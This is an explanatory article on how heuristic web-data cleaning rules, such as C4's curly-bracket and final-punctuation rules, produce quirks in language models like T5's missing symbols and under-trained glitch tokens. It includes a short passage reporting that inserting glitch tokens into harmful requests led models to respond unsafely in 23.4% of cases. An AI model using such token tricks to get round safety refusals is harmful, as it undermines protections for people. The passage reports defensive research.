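# How crude data-cleaning rules shape what language models know and do

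## Web cleaning rules and how their effects are tested

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. It does most of this learning in pretraining, the first and largest stage, when it works through hundreds of billions or even trillions of words, mostly from web pages. Much of the raw web text consists of menus, error messages, keyword lists for search engines and gibberish, and there is far too much of it to sort by hand. So developers clean it with rules, which the technical literature often calls heuristic filters. These rules are fixed tests that take little computation, such as "drop every line that lacks final punctuation" or "drop every page with a word from this list", and they remove text without judging what it means.

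The rules delete far more than they keep. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published the training set C4 both with and without its rules. The English pages from one monthly web crawl contained 1.4 trillion words and punctuation marks, and the cleaned set contained 156 billion, about a ninth. Some of the missing text is duplicate, but much of it is of particular kinds, so a model trained on the remainder is trained on less of those kinds, or none.

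Often the only visible effect of a cleaning rule is a slightly different average score. A quirk is a specific, testable oddity of a trained model, such as a symbol it cannot write or a skill it lacks. It is hard to tell whether a given rule caused a given quirk, because many parties process a web page before a model trains on it.

### From web page to training text

The first step is crawling the web. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers.

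A crawled page is HTML code, so a program must next extract the readable text. Common Crawl offers both the raw page and a ready-made plain-text version. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that the plain-text version kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. They extracted the text again from the raw pages, and models trained on their version scored better. Extraction is therefore also a filter, removing text before any cleaning rule runs.

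The next step is language identification. A small classifier guesses each page's language, typically from short runs of letters, and gives a confidence score that the developer compares with a threshold. The builders of C4 required a 0.99 probability of English. Later builders set lower thresholds. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.5 for Dolma, and even the 0.5 threshold removed 61.7% of Dolma's web pages.

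The cleaning rules usually come next, followed by deduplication, which removes repeated text. For C4, this meant keeping one copy of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once. Other dataset builders compare whole documents and drop one of any pair that overlaps too much. The order of the steps varies by dataset.

Last, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, and gives each a number. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words. Some tokenizers have a closed vocabulary, with one catch-all token for everything outside it. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe the tokenizer they built for DeepMind's Gopher model. It had 32,000 entries and used raw bytes for anything unlisted, so it could in principle represent any string. But it normalized characters first, which turned a raised 5 into an ordinary 5, so exponents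 were lost without any cleaning rule. A symbol can go missing at any of these stages.

### The two founding rule sets

Most open training sets draw their cleaning rules from two lists. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues wrote the first for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which they used to train the T5 model in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Rae and colleagues wrote the second for MassiveText, Gopher's training set, and applied its quality and repetition rules only to the web portion, MassiveWeb.

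| What the rule tests | C4 (2019) | MassiveText, web portion (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English with probability of at least 0.99 | Non-English documents removed |
| Line endings | Keep only lines ending in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or end quotation mark | More than 30% of lines ending in an ellipsis: drop the document |
| Length | At least 3 words per line and 5 sentences per page | 50 to 100,000 words per document |
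| Word length | No rule | Mean of 3 to 10 characters |
| Offensive or explicit content | Drop any page with a word on a public list of "bad" words | Google's SafeSearch filter, no word list |
| Code and symbols | Drop any page with a curly bracket | Drop if hash signs or ellipses exceed 0.1 per word |
| Page furniture | Drop lines with the word "Javascript" and pages with "lorem ipsum" | Drop if more than 90% of lines start with a bullet |
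| Letters | No rule | At least 80% of words contain a letter |
| Common words | No rule | At least two of: the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with |
| Repetition inside a document | No rule | 13 limits, e.g. duplicate lines 30%, most frequent two-word phrase 20% of characters |
| Repetition across documents | Keep one copy of any repeated three-sentence span | Drop one of any two documents with similarity above 0.8 |

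The C4 rules target faults noticed in the crawl. Many pages carried a warning to switch Javascript on, so the rules removed every line containing that word. They also removed pages containing a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in programming languages and rare in ordinary prose. Rae and colleagues chose crude rules for MassiveText partly because they seemed less biased than the alternatives. A common alternative is to train a classifier on text that is agreed to be good, such as Wikipedia, and keep whatever resembles it. Rae and colleagues avoided this because such a classifier might erase dialects and the writing of particular groups. They also avoided word lists, citing the finding of Dodge and colleagues that these remove inoffensive text associated with minorities.

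There is reason to expect crude rules to have strong effects, though, because nearly all of them are hard cut-offs that remove all text on the wrong side of the line. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* contrasts this with random selection, which lets some of the failing text through, and warns that a hard cut-off can harm a model's grasp of the feature the rule measures. A model may be able to learn about lists or brackets from a few examples, but not if the rule removes them all.

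### One page under both sets of rules

An invented recipe page makes the difference concrete.

| Line | Text on the page | Fate under C4's line rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red lentil soup for a cold evening | Removed: no final punctuation |
| 2 | - 200 g red lentils | Removed: no final punctuation |
| 3 | - 1 onion, chopped | Removed: no final punctuation |
| 4 | - 2 carrots, sliced | Removed: no final punctuation |
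| 5 | - 1 liter vegetable stock | Removed: no final punctuation |
| 6 | Fry the onion and the carrots in oil until they soften and turn gold. | Kept |
| 7 | Add the lentils and the stock, then simmer for half an hour with the lid on. | Kept |
| 8 | .recipe-card { color: #333; } | Removed: no final punctuation |
| 9 | This site uses cookies to improve your visit. | Removed: cookie notice |
| 10 | Print this recipe | Removed: no final punctuation |

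Line 9 is a proper sentence and would pass the punctuation test, but a rule against cookie and terms-of-use statements removes it. The original published list omits this rule, but Penedo and colleagues include it among C4's filters.

The next rules act on the whole page. Line 8 contains a curly bracket, so the rule as published removes the entire page. Some published code for C4-style cleaning looks for brackets only in lines that have passed the punctuation test. In that version, line 8 is removed first, and its bracket doesn't affect the rest of the page. Even without the bracket, the page fails because only two sentences remain and the minimum is five. With three more sentences of instructions, those five sentences would have survived, and the model would have trained on a method for soup with no quantities in it.

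MassiveText's rules keep or drop whole documents without editing them. If every string between spaces counts as a word, the page has 71 words with a mean length of 4.1 characters. Four of its ten lines are bullets, no line repeats, and it has one hash sign and four of the eight common words. Sixty of the 71 words, or 85%, include a letter. The page therefore passes intact, and unless extraction has already removed them, the styling code and the cookie notice enter the training set with the recipe. But only three more ingredient lines like "- 2 eggs" would lower the share of words with letters to 63 in 80, or 79%, and the rules would drop the whole page.

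### How the rules spread

Later builders copied these lists more often than they wrote new ones. Penedo and colleagues report that RefinedWeb used rules inspired by MassiveText. Dolma combined rules from MassiveText and C4. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used MassiveText's quality and repetition rules at the original thresholds and added most of C4's, leaving out the punctuation rule because it deleted too much. DCLM, a 2024 benchmark that holds the training recipe fixed so that only the data vary, built its baseline set on a reproduction of RefinedWeb's rules, and so inherited MassiveText's ideas indirectly. The open model Olmo 3 has a training set of about 6 trillion tokens, named Dolma 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this set as drawing largely on the same types of source as earlier open recipes, including the first Dolma.

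These thresholds have changed little in later pipelines. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a new cleaning pipeline, still requires a document to have 50 to 100,000 words, a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters, and a letter in 80% of its words. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the approach to many languages with a separate list of common words for each, but still requires a document to contain at least two of them. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, describes a version of Dolma's filter that applies the limits of 3 and 10 to the median word length instead of the mean. A threshold that one team picked for English web pages in 2020 can thus shape models trained by people who never examined it, and any quirk it causes may appear in many models.

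### Four levels of evidence

Evidence that a rule caused a quirk comes in four strengths.

Level 1 is a documented rule and a matching gap in the data. For example, the published C4 rules are enough to predict that C4 has almost no curly brackets. A model trained on C4 may still handle curly brackets well, because many models also train on other sources. Gopher's training data was 10% C4 and 3% GitHub code, which is full of brackets. If a model does have trouble with them, the tokenizer may be the cause.

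At level 2, researchers examine the discarded text. Dodge and colleagues are the standard example. They released the finished C4 along with a version made without the word list and a version with no rules beyond language identification, so that anyone could compare them. They also measured whose writing the word list removed. Such an audit can establish what text is missing, how much, and whose it was, but not whether removing it changed a model, because it does not retrain one.

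Level 3 is a correlation across models. Models trained on filtered data show the oddity and models trained on other data do not, or the oddity grows as the filtering gets stricter. But models from different developers also differ in size, tokenizer, source mix and later training, and any of these could produce the pattern. A match between one model and one dataset is even weaker evidence. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model called UnifiedQA and found that it linked the word "Jewish" with positive descriptions and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues presented the two findings as corroboration, which seems right, but the findings do not prove that the text produced the bias.

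Only level 4 tests the cause directly. In an ablation, researchers train otherwise identical models with and without one step. In counterfactual retraining, they train again without some of the data and check whether the behavior changes. Both methods can show that a rule made a difference in the setting tested, but the result may not hold in a much larger model or with other sources in the mix. Rae and colleagues noted that they could not train Gopher more than once because of the cost. Most large models are also too expensive to retrain, so researchers also try to estimate the influence of individual texts without retraining, or to forecast the behavior of large models from small ones.

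### How an ablation works

An ablation needs something to measure. The most direct measure is loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and for a held-out text of n tokens the loss is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | all tokens before i)

Loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and higher scores are usually better.

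Quirks are hard to detect from averages of this kind. Suppose a symbol makes up one in every 10,000 tokens of a test text, and a cleaning rule raises the model's loss on that symbol from 2 to 12. The average loss would rise by only 0.001, which nobody would notice.

To test a rule, researchers prepare two versions of the data, one with the rule applied and one without, and train the same model design on each for the same number of tokens. Two runs on the same version still differ a little, because training starts from random values and draws a random sample of the data. Researchers therefore repeat each run with a different seed, the number that fixes those random choices. Penedo and colleagues used models of 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 28 billion tokens per run for most filtering tests, and two seeds for each version of the data. They trained more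 than 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 hours of processor time. Two seeds give only a rough idea of how much runs vary, but adding seeds would have taken much more processor time.

Testing a cleaning rule can contradict expectations. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all their snapshots together would help, but they found little gain. They then trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot, one on the tenth that survived deduplication and the other on text from the nine tenths that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. When they inspected the pages afterwards, they found more advertisements and keyword lists in the text that had survived.

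Raffel and colleagues trained T5's baseline model on C4 and on an unfiltered version of it, for about 34 billion tokens each. The model trained on the unfiltered version did worse on every task, scoring 68.04 against 71.36 on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE. Because this ablation removed all the rules and the deduplication at once, it doesn't show which rule helped, and some rules may have done harm that the others outweighed.

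To keep the comparison fair, the models in an ablation train on the same number of tokens, since a model that trains for longer usually gets better. But when a rule removes one kind of text, more of the remaining text has to fill its place. If the rule removes a share p of the tokens, the share of every other kind of text grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so removing 30% gives each one about 43% more weight. The ablation therefore measures the combined effect of losing one kind of text and gaining more of all the others.

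The second change can be large. Raffel and colleagues also cut C4 down to news sites alone. This raised the share of news without adding any, yet the exact-match score on ReCoRD, a reading test built from news articles, rose from 68.16 to 73.72. When Rae and colleagues varied the data mix for Gopher, more books likewise lowered the loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in books. So a gain of a point or two after filtering may have little to do with whether the deleted text was harmful. Reweighting is a much less convincing explanation when a model cannot write a symbol at all, which is one reason to study quirks separately from average scores.

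Training on fewer tokens avoids the reweighting, but then the two models differ in how long they trained. Researchers can also restore a measured amount of the deleted text and see whether the behavior returns, which comes closest to testing the effect of the text itself. A strict rule may leave less text than the training budget calls for, so the model trains on the same pages repeatedly. For T5, repeating the data 64 times made little difference, but repeating it 1,024 times lowered the score on GLUE, another language-understanding benchmark, from 83.28 to 79.55.

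The choice of benchmark also limits what these tests can show. Small models often score no better than chance on hard tasks, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that the differences between them can be hard to distinguish from noise. Penedo and colleagues therefore chose benchmarks on which small models beat chance, improve steadily during training and vary little between runs. This is sensible for ranking datasets, but it also means that many filtering decisions rest on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A model that cannot handle brackets, recipes or French could still do well on these questions, and the gap would be found only if someone suspected it and wrote a test for it.

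## The curly bracket rule and the symbols T5 could not write

T5, the model that Raffel and colleagues trained on C4, cannot write a curly bracket. Where code or a data record needs one, T5 outputs the token it uses for any unknown text. This would not show up in average scores, which Penedo and colleagues later found the bracket rule barely changes. But only a few steps connect the rule to the missing symbol, and most of them can be checked.

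### From the rule to the failed output

Raffel and colleagues dropped every page containing "{" from C4 to keep out program code. The rule covers only the opening bracket, but a closing bracket rarely appears without one, so C4 should have very few of either.

Raffel and colleagues then built T5's vocabulary largely from the cleaned text. They used SentencePiece, a program that picks a fixed number of words and word pieces from a text sample, and set the number at 32,000. The sample was ten parts English C4 to one part each of German, French and Romanian web pages, because T5 would later have to translate into those languages. About 77% of the sample had therefore been through the bracket rule. They don't say whether the other 23% had.

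The resulting vocabulary has no entry for "{" or "}", and T5's tokenizer cannot encode a character that is not in it. In *CodeT5*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) adapted T5's design to programming tasks and compared its tokenizer with one of their own. They found that T5's tokenizer turned both brackets into the unknown token, which they called "a severe problem".

A post on the Hugging Face forum, *&lt;unk&gt; token in the output instead curly braces*, shows the result. The user had fine-tuned T5, meaning trained it further on examples of one task, to write queries for the MongoDB database. The query should have been:

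`db.movies.find({"title": "The Poor Little Rich Girl"}, {"writers": 1})`

With a question mark standing for the unknown token, T5 wrote:

`db.movies.find(?"title": "The Poor Little Rich Girl"?, ?"writers": 1?)`

T5 put an unknown token in each of the four places where a bracket belonged, so it had learned the query's grammar and lacked only the symbols. The user asked whether the model had also been producing unknown tokens during training. It must have been, because the tokenizer had already replaced every bracket in the training examples with the unknown token.

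A model whose vocabulary lacks curly brackets cannot write them. It is less certain that the cleaning rule kept them out of the vocabulary, because the evidence is the published recipe, not a controlled test. Raffel and colleagues used one vocabulary for all their experiments, with a tokenizer built mostly from filtered text, so even training the model on unfiltered text could not have restored the brackets.

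### What the other missing symbols suggest

T5's vocabulary also lacks the less-than sign, "&lt;". Hugging Face's *T5* documentation page shows the tokenizer splitting a string that starts with "&lt;" and ends with "&gt;". Matching the output numbers to the characters shows that "&lt;" becomes 2, the number for the unknown token, while "&gt;" has its own number, 3155. The underscore, which is also more common in code than in prose, has an entry too.

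C4 has no rule about "&lt;". SentencePiece normally leaves out the rarest characters in its sample, which is most likely why T5 could not write this one. On web pages, "&gt;" appears in menu trails and quoted emails, but "&lt;" mostly opens HTML tags, which text extraction removes.

The bracket rule is enough to explain why C4 lacks curly brackets, but T5 might have lacked them without it. T5 also lacks "&lt;", which no rule targeted. And C4's punctuation rule deletes most lines of code, because they end in a semicolon or a bracket instead of a period.

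Vocabulary size is a poor explanation for why T5 could not write either symbol. Wang and colleagues' tokenizer had 32,000 entries, the same size as T5's, but they built it from source code and had it operate on bytes, so it can represent any character. It also split code into 30% to 45% fewer tokens than T5's did.

T5's tokenizer strips out line breaks when it normalizes text, before splitting it into tokens. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Heydarnoori (2024) reported this in *GIRT-Model*. They had fine-tuned T5 to write templates for reporting software problems, which depend on line breaks. C4 pages consist of many lines, so no cleaning rule can account for this loss.

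| Missing from T5 | Did a C4 rule target it? | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| { and } | Yes, the opening bracket | The bracket rule, perhaps with help from the punctuation rule | Documented recipe, no controlled test |
| &lt; | No | Too rare in the vocabulary sample | Inference |
| Line breaks | No | Normalization in the tokenizer | Follows from how the tokenizer works |

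Normalization still damages code in recent models. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a new Turkish model, notes that standard normalization removes indentation, so two different programs can become the same tokens. It compares four tokenizers on 540 code files by how often text survives conversion into tokens and back. The text survived 100% of the time with the new tokenizer, 96% and 49% with two others, and never with an older one called BERTurk. A round-trip test like this takes almost no compute and would have exposed T5's missing brackets before training.

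Later relatives of T5 can write curly brackets, but they differ from it in too many ways to isolate the rule's effect. Google's multilingual version, mT5, has a vocabulary several times as large and encodes characters outside it as bytes, so it can represent a bracket whatever its training text contained. EleutherAI's *Pile-T5* (2024), which Raffel co-wrote, describes a T5 retrained on a new dataset that includes code, with a new tokenizer that includes common code characters. On a test of describing code in English, the largest version scored 18.55, against 17.67 for a standard T5 trained on as many tokens.

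EleutherAI credits both changes for the gain, but the scores for individual languages offer little evidence that the brackets helped. At the largest size, the biggest improvements were in Python (1.64 points) and Ruby (1.42), which use curly brackets sparingly, while the score for Java, which uses them heavily, fell by 0.65. At the smallest size the gains were more even. The test also asks only for English output, and a model can apparently describe a program fairly well without seeing its brackets, even though it can't write a program that needs them.

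### Repairing the vocabulary

In *Doc2Dict*, Townsend, Ito-Fisher and colleagues (2021) used T5 to read business documents and write out their contents as structured records. The formats for such records rely on the symbols that T5 lacks. T5 has 100 extra tokens that mark the gaps in the text it learns to fill in during pretraining. Townsend and colleagues reassigned some of these tokens to the missing symbols, then fine-tuned the model as usual.

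They compared four formats on ATIS, a set of requests for flight information. The model had to identify what each speaker wanted (the intent) and pick out details such as cities (the entities). The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Format | Symbols it normally needs that T5 lacks | Intent | Entities | Output a program could not parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | { and } | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.2% |
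| Python text | { and } | 0.971 | 0.950 | 0.4% |
| XML | &lt; | 0.969 | 0.949 | 0.2% |
| YAML | Line breaks | 0.970 | 0.951 | 0.3% |

The differences are negligible, and only 0.26% of all outputs failed to parse. Townsend and colleagues point out that T5 could not have encountered these formats in pretraining, since it had no tokens for them. Fine-tuning therefore taught it both the symbols and how to use them. They did not test an unrepaired T5 for comparison, so the table shows that the repair was sufficient but not how much it improved the results.

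A pair of text-to-SQL models, which turn questions into database queries, comes closer to that comparison. SQL queries often use "&lt;". In *Text-to-Sql model keeps missing "&lt;" token*, a forum user describes fine-tuning T5 on a large set of SQL examples and finding that every "&lt;" was missing from the output. Changing the number of passes through the data and adding examples containing "&lt;" did not help, because the tokenizer turned each "&lt;" into the unknown token before the model trained on it.

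tscholak, in *added_tokens.json*, solved the problem for another text-to-SQL version of T5 with a file of 27 bytes. It adds two entries to the vocabulary, " &lt;" and " &lt;=", each with a leading space. These entries had no pretraining behind them at all, so the model had to learn them entirely from SQL examples. Nikeghbal and colleagues did something similar for their templates, adding tokens for the line break and for an HTML comment mark that begins with "&lt;".

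Adding the missing symbols can break the tokenizer. In *2 possible bugs for adding new tokens to T5*, a user found that after they added a plain "&lt;", the tokenizer stopped recognizing its own markers for unknown text and for the end of a text, because both begin with "&lt;". The leading space in tscholak's entries may avoid this clash.

These repairs show that the fault was in the vocabulary, not the rest of the model. With a few new vocabulary entries, T5 could learn to use brackets and comparison signs through ordinary fine-tuning. A user who did not know the symbols were missing could keep adding training examples without ever fixing the problem.

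### Tokens without training text

The opposite fault is a vocabulary entry that hardly ever appeared in the model's training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Researchers call such entries glitch tokens because a model that receives one may produce garbled or unrelated text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) prefer the term "under-trained tokens", which describes the cause.

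Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The program that builds the vocabulary starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a text sample, so a string that occurs often in the sample gets its own token. If developers then train the model on other text where that string is rare, the model has almost no examples from which to learn the token.

A single file can be enough to create an under-trained token. StarCoder2's developers published the text sample used to build its tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo traced several of the model's under-trained tokens to individual documents in it. One document, a list of answers to a word game that sorted words by dialect, produced tokens for Swiss German dialects.

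### Finding them in the model's weights

Land and Bartolo looked for these tokens in the model itself, since developers seldom publish their training data. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Most models use one set of embeddings for input text and another for output, though some use the same set for both.

For reading, the sign of an under-trained token is an embedding close to zero. Many developers use weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at each training step. An ordinary token's embedding also receives regular updates from the text, but an unused one only shrinks. (If the developers apply no weight decay to the embeddings, an unused one keeps its starting value, which is usually small too.)

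Writing works differently, because every training step lowers the score of all the tokens that were not the correct next one. A token that is never correct only ever moves away, in the same direction as the other unused tokens. Land and Bartolo took tokens they knew to be unused, such as placeholders, and averaged their embeddings to get a reference u. For each token i with embedding Eᵢ they then calculated

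distance = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

This is the cosine distance, which is near 0 when the two embeddings point the same way. A small distance therefore marks a suspect.

They tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. A token counted as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They checked the method on OLMo, an open model, by counting how often each token occurred in its training data, and the embedding measures closely tracked those counts. When they ran the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 from the most suspicious 2%, so testing only that 2% had missed few.

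Every model tested had some under-trained tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Confirmed counts ranged from 6 in Jamba to 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B, though models with large vocabularies also had more candidates to test.

### Is data cleaning to blame?

Some of these models share a tokenizer but trained on different text, which allows a partial test of the cause.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed / tested |
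|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J 6B | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 / 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers used the Pile both to build the tokenizer and to train the model, and Pythia was also trained on the Pile. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has more than ten times as many confirmed tokens. The pattern is weaker for GPT-2's tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2.

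Land and Bartolo conclude that a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's text is one of the main causes of under-trained tokens, along with large vocabularies. The table supports this conclusion, but it is level 3 evidence, a correlation across models, and reveals little about cleaning in particular. OLMo's data differed from the Pile in both its cleaning rules and its mix of sources. One of OLMo's under-trained tokens is "medscimonit", apparently from the name of a medical journal. A cleaning rule may have removed that string, or OLMo's developers may have collected fewer medical papers.

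Model size and length of training may matter too. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed tokens, while Gemma 7B, which has the same vocabulary, has 800. Some cases are unrelated to the choice of text. Byte-pair encoding leaves behind fragments of longer tokens, such as " TheNitrome" from the username " TheNitromeFan", and these stay rare even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same data. Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently", which probably come from a fault in handling line breaks.

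Comparing models trained with and without cleaning could isolate its effect if both used the same tokenizer and sources, but Land and Bartolo did not run this comparison. They advise developers to process text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and using it, and to check for under-trained tokens after a small test run.

### Glitch tokens in current models

The problem persists in newer models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite user reports of it in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, and classed between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries as glitch tokens.

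Most of the apparent increase over the earlier 0.1% to 1% probably comes from a broader definition. Tang and colleagues counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Repetition failures alone make up between 6.8% and 9.6% of the vocabulary, and even these include any answer that was not an exact match. Land and Bartolo confirmed 53 under-trained tokens in one version of Mistral 7B, while Tang and colleagues found 3,058 repetition failures in another. A model can fail these tests on a token that appeared often in its training data, so the newer counts do not show how many tokens are under-trained.

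The failures affect ordinary use. One model that Tang and colleagues tested described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the words were written without the space, as a single glitch token. The researchers also added glitch tokens to 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models responded unsafely to 23.4% of the requests.

Their repair leaves the model unchanged. For each glitch token, it searches for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text and that the model handles well, then substitutes this sequence whenever the glitch token comes up. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, so the model could often handle the same text when it was split into normal tokens. The repair also cut the share of unsafe responses to 6.1%. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no alternative spelling, so the method cannot repair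 them.

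## The rule that lines must end in punctuation

C4's rule that every line must end in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark has been tested more directly than the bracket rule. Three research teams have trained models to test it or a similar rule.

The rule relies on the fact that sentences usually end in punctuation, while menus, buttons and lists of links seldom do. But much advertising is written in complete sentences, and useful text such as ingredients, table rows, casual chat messages and most verse tends to fail. In the usual text of William Blake's "The Tyger", the first three lines end in commas or a semicolon, so the rule would cut the opening stanza down to "Could frame thy fearful symmetry?" A play that prints each speaker's name on a separate line would lose the names and keep most of the speeches. Dialogue in a novel is more likely to survive, because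 the rule accepts a closing quotation mark.

Headings usually fail this rule too. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, blames the rule for destroying more of C4's structure than any other step, and notes that the builders of the Pile, another open training set, called it "too aggressive" in 2020. Some headings do end in punctuation. The Project Gutenberg text of *Moby-Dick* prints its chapter titles with a final period, as in "CHAPTER 1. Loomings.", so nearly all of them would satisfy the rule.

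### Testing C4's rules separately

Penedo and colleagues took up the rule because models trained on the older and much smaller C4 dataset still did better than theirs on a benchmark called HellaSwag, even though their data matched RefinedWeb after basic filtering and deduplication. Each HellaSwag question gives the start of a description of an everyday scene and four possible endings. The model must pick the most plausible one, so guessing scores 25%.

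To find out what C4 had that their own dataset lacked, they started with the 2019 snapshot that Raffel and colleagues had used to build C4 and cleaned it with their own basic steps. They then applied C4's rules, singly and together, and trained their usual small models on each version.

| C4 rules applied | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Curly bracket | 2.8% | Small gain |
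| "Word lengths" | 4.3% | Small gain |
| Final punctuation | About 30% | Largest gain from a single rule |
| All except final punctuation | About 7% | Larger gain than final punctuation alone |
| All | Not reported | Matches C4 |

The paper's label "word lengths" probably refers to C4's minimum lengths, since C4's published list has no rule about the length of words. The rules on "lorem ipsum", Javascript and cookie notices had no separate runs because each removed less than 0.5% of tokens.

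The punctuation rule helped, but the other rules together helped more and deleted about a quarter as much text. Penedo and colleagues had 20 trillion tokens at this stage. If the punctuation rule removed 30% from every snapshot, it would have deleted 6 trillion of them, so they left it out and kept the other rules.

### A softer version

Penedo and colleagues then looked for rules that would give a similar benefit while removing less text. Earlier dataset builders had mostly read samples of bad pages and made up rules to catch them. Penedo and colleagues instead compared a worse dataset with a better one, both drawn from the 2013 snapshot. The worse one was the tenth of the snapshot that had survived deduplication across all snapshots, and the better one was the snapshot with only its own duplicates removed.

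They computed more than 50 statistics for the pages in each set, such as the number of lines, the average line length and the amount of repeated text. When a statistic differed clearly between the two sets, they used its histograms to set a threshold where the worse set began to have the larger share of pages. For the fraction of lines ending in punctuation, the threshold was 0.12. This method produced 16 candidate rules. They tested each one by training models on the 2019 snapshot, and kept three.

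| Drop the page if | Tokens removed | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% | 42.85 |
| At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% | 42.78 |
| At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% | 42.65 |

Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about one point. The resulting data beat C4. (The appendix to the FineWeb paper gives the threshold for duplicated lines as 1% instead of 10%, and the share removed by the short-line rule as 3.37%.)

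The choice among the 16 candidate rules looks less secure than the procedure behind it, because their scores ran only from 42.03 to 42.93 and part of that range is probably noise. One candidate dropped pages whose lines averaged fewer than 56 characters, which removed 6.48% of tokens and scored 42.12. A variant removed exactly half as much, apparently by sparing half of the failing pages at random, and had the highest score, 42.93. With the limit lowered to 40 characters, the same kind of variant removed 1.50% and had the lowest score, 42.03. It is hard to believe that such a small change in the data moved the average by 0.9 points. Penedo and colleagues did not adopt the highest-scoring rule. The combined rules have better support than any single rule, because they also improved results in much longer runs of 350 billion tokens.

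Another variant applied the 12% threshold but kept pages on which no line ended in punctuation. Those pages, which presumably include many tables, lists and poems, held 4.32% of all tokens. FineWeb removes them, although keeping them only lowered the score from 42.85 to 42.72, a difference too small to count as evidence that they do harm.

The softer rule keeps or removes whole pages, so it does not strip the unpunctuated lines out of a page that also has prose. The lentil soup recipe that lost all its ingredients under C4's line rule would pass all three new rules intact, leaving aside the curly bracket in its styling code. Three of its ten lines end in punctuation, and six are shorter than 30 characters. But three more short ingredients would raise the share of short lines from 60% to 69%, which is enough to remove the whole recipe.

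### Two more tests

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) got a better result for the punctuation rule. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and compared rule sets on perplexity and a set of benchmarks. The punctuation rule alone beat the full C4 and MassiveText rule sets. Adding it to the MassiveText rules worked best, so they used that combination for the Dolma dataset. The punctuation rule marked 22.73% of characters for removal, compared with 15.23% for the MassiveText rules.

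It is unclear whether they tested the same rule. The main text of the Dolma paper describes a rule that removes paragraphs without final punctuation, while the dataset's documentation describes one that removes whole documents if more than half of their lines lack it. The first rule would take the headings out of every article. The second would leave them in but remove entire lists. If the documentation is right, the Dolma rule is a stricter version of FineWeb's, with a threshold of 50% instead of 12%, and it would delete the whole soup recipe.

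The starting text also differed, because Dolma's pages had already been through a step that deletes paragraphs repeated across many pages. That step removed about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation, which left much less clutter for a punctuation rule to catch.

In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) got better results with the full MassiveText rule set than with the full C4 set. Their dataset, RedPajama-V2, keeps web text unfiltered and attaches 46 measurements to each document so that users can apply whichever rules they like. The team trained models of 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each and models of 1.6 billion parameters on 350 billion. Trained on a 2023 snapshot, the smaller model averaged 37.6 over ten benchmarks with the MassiveText rules and 36.8 with the C4 rules, both after near-duplicate removal. It averaged 36.4 with neither filtering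 nor deduplication.

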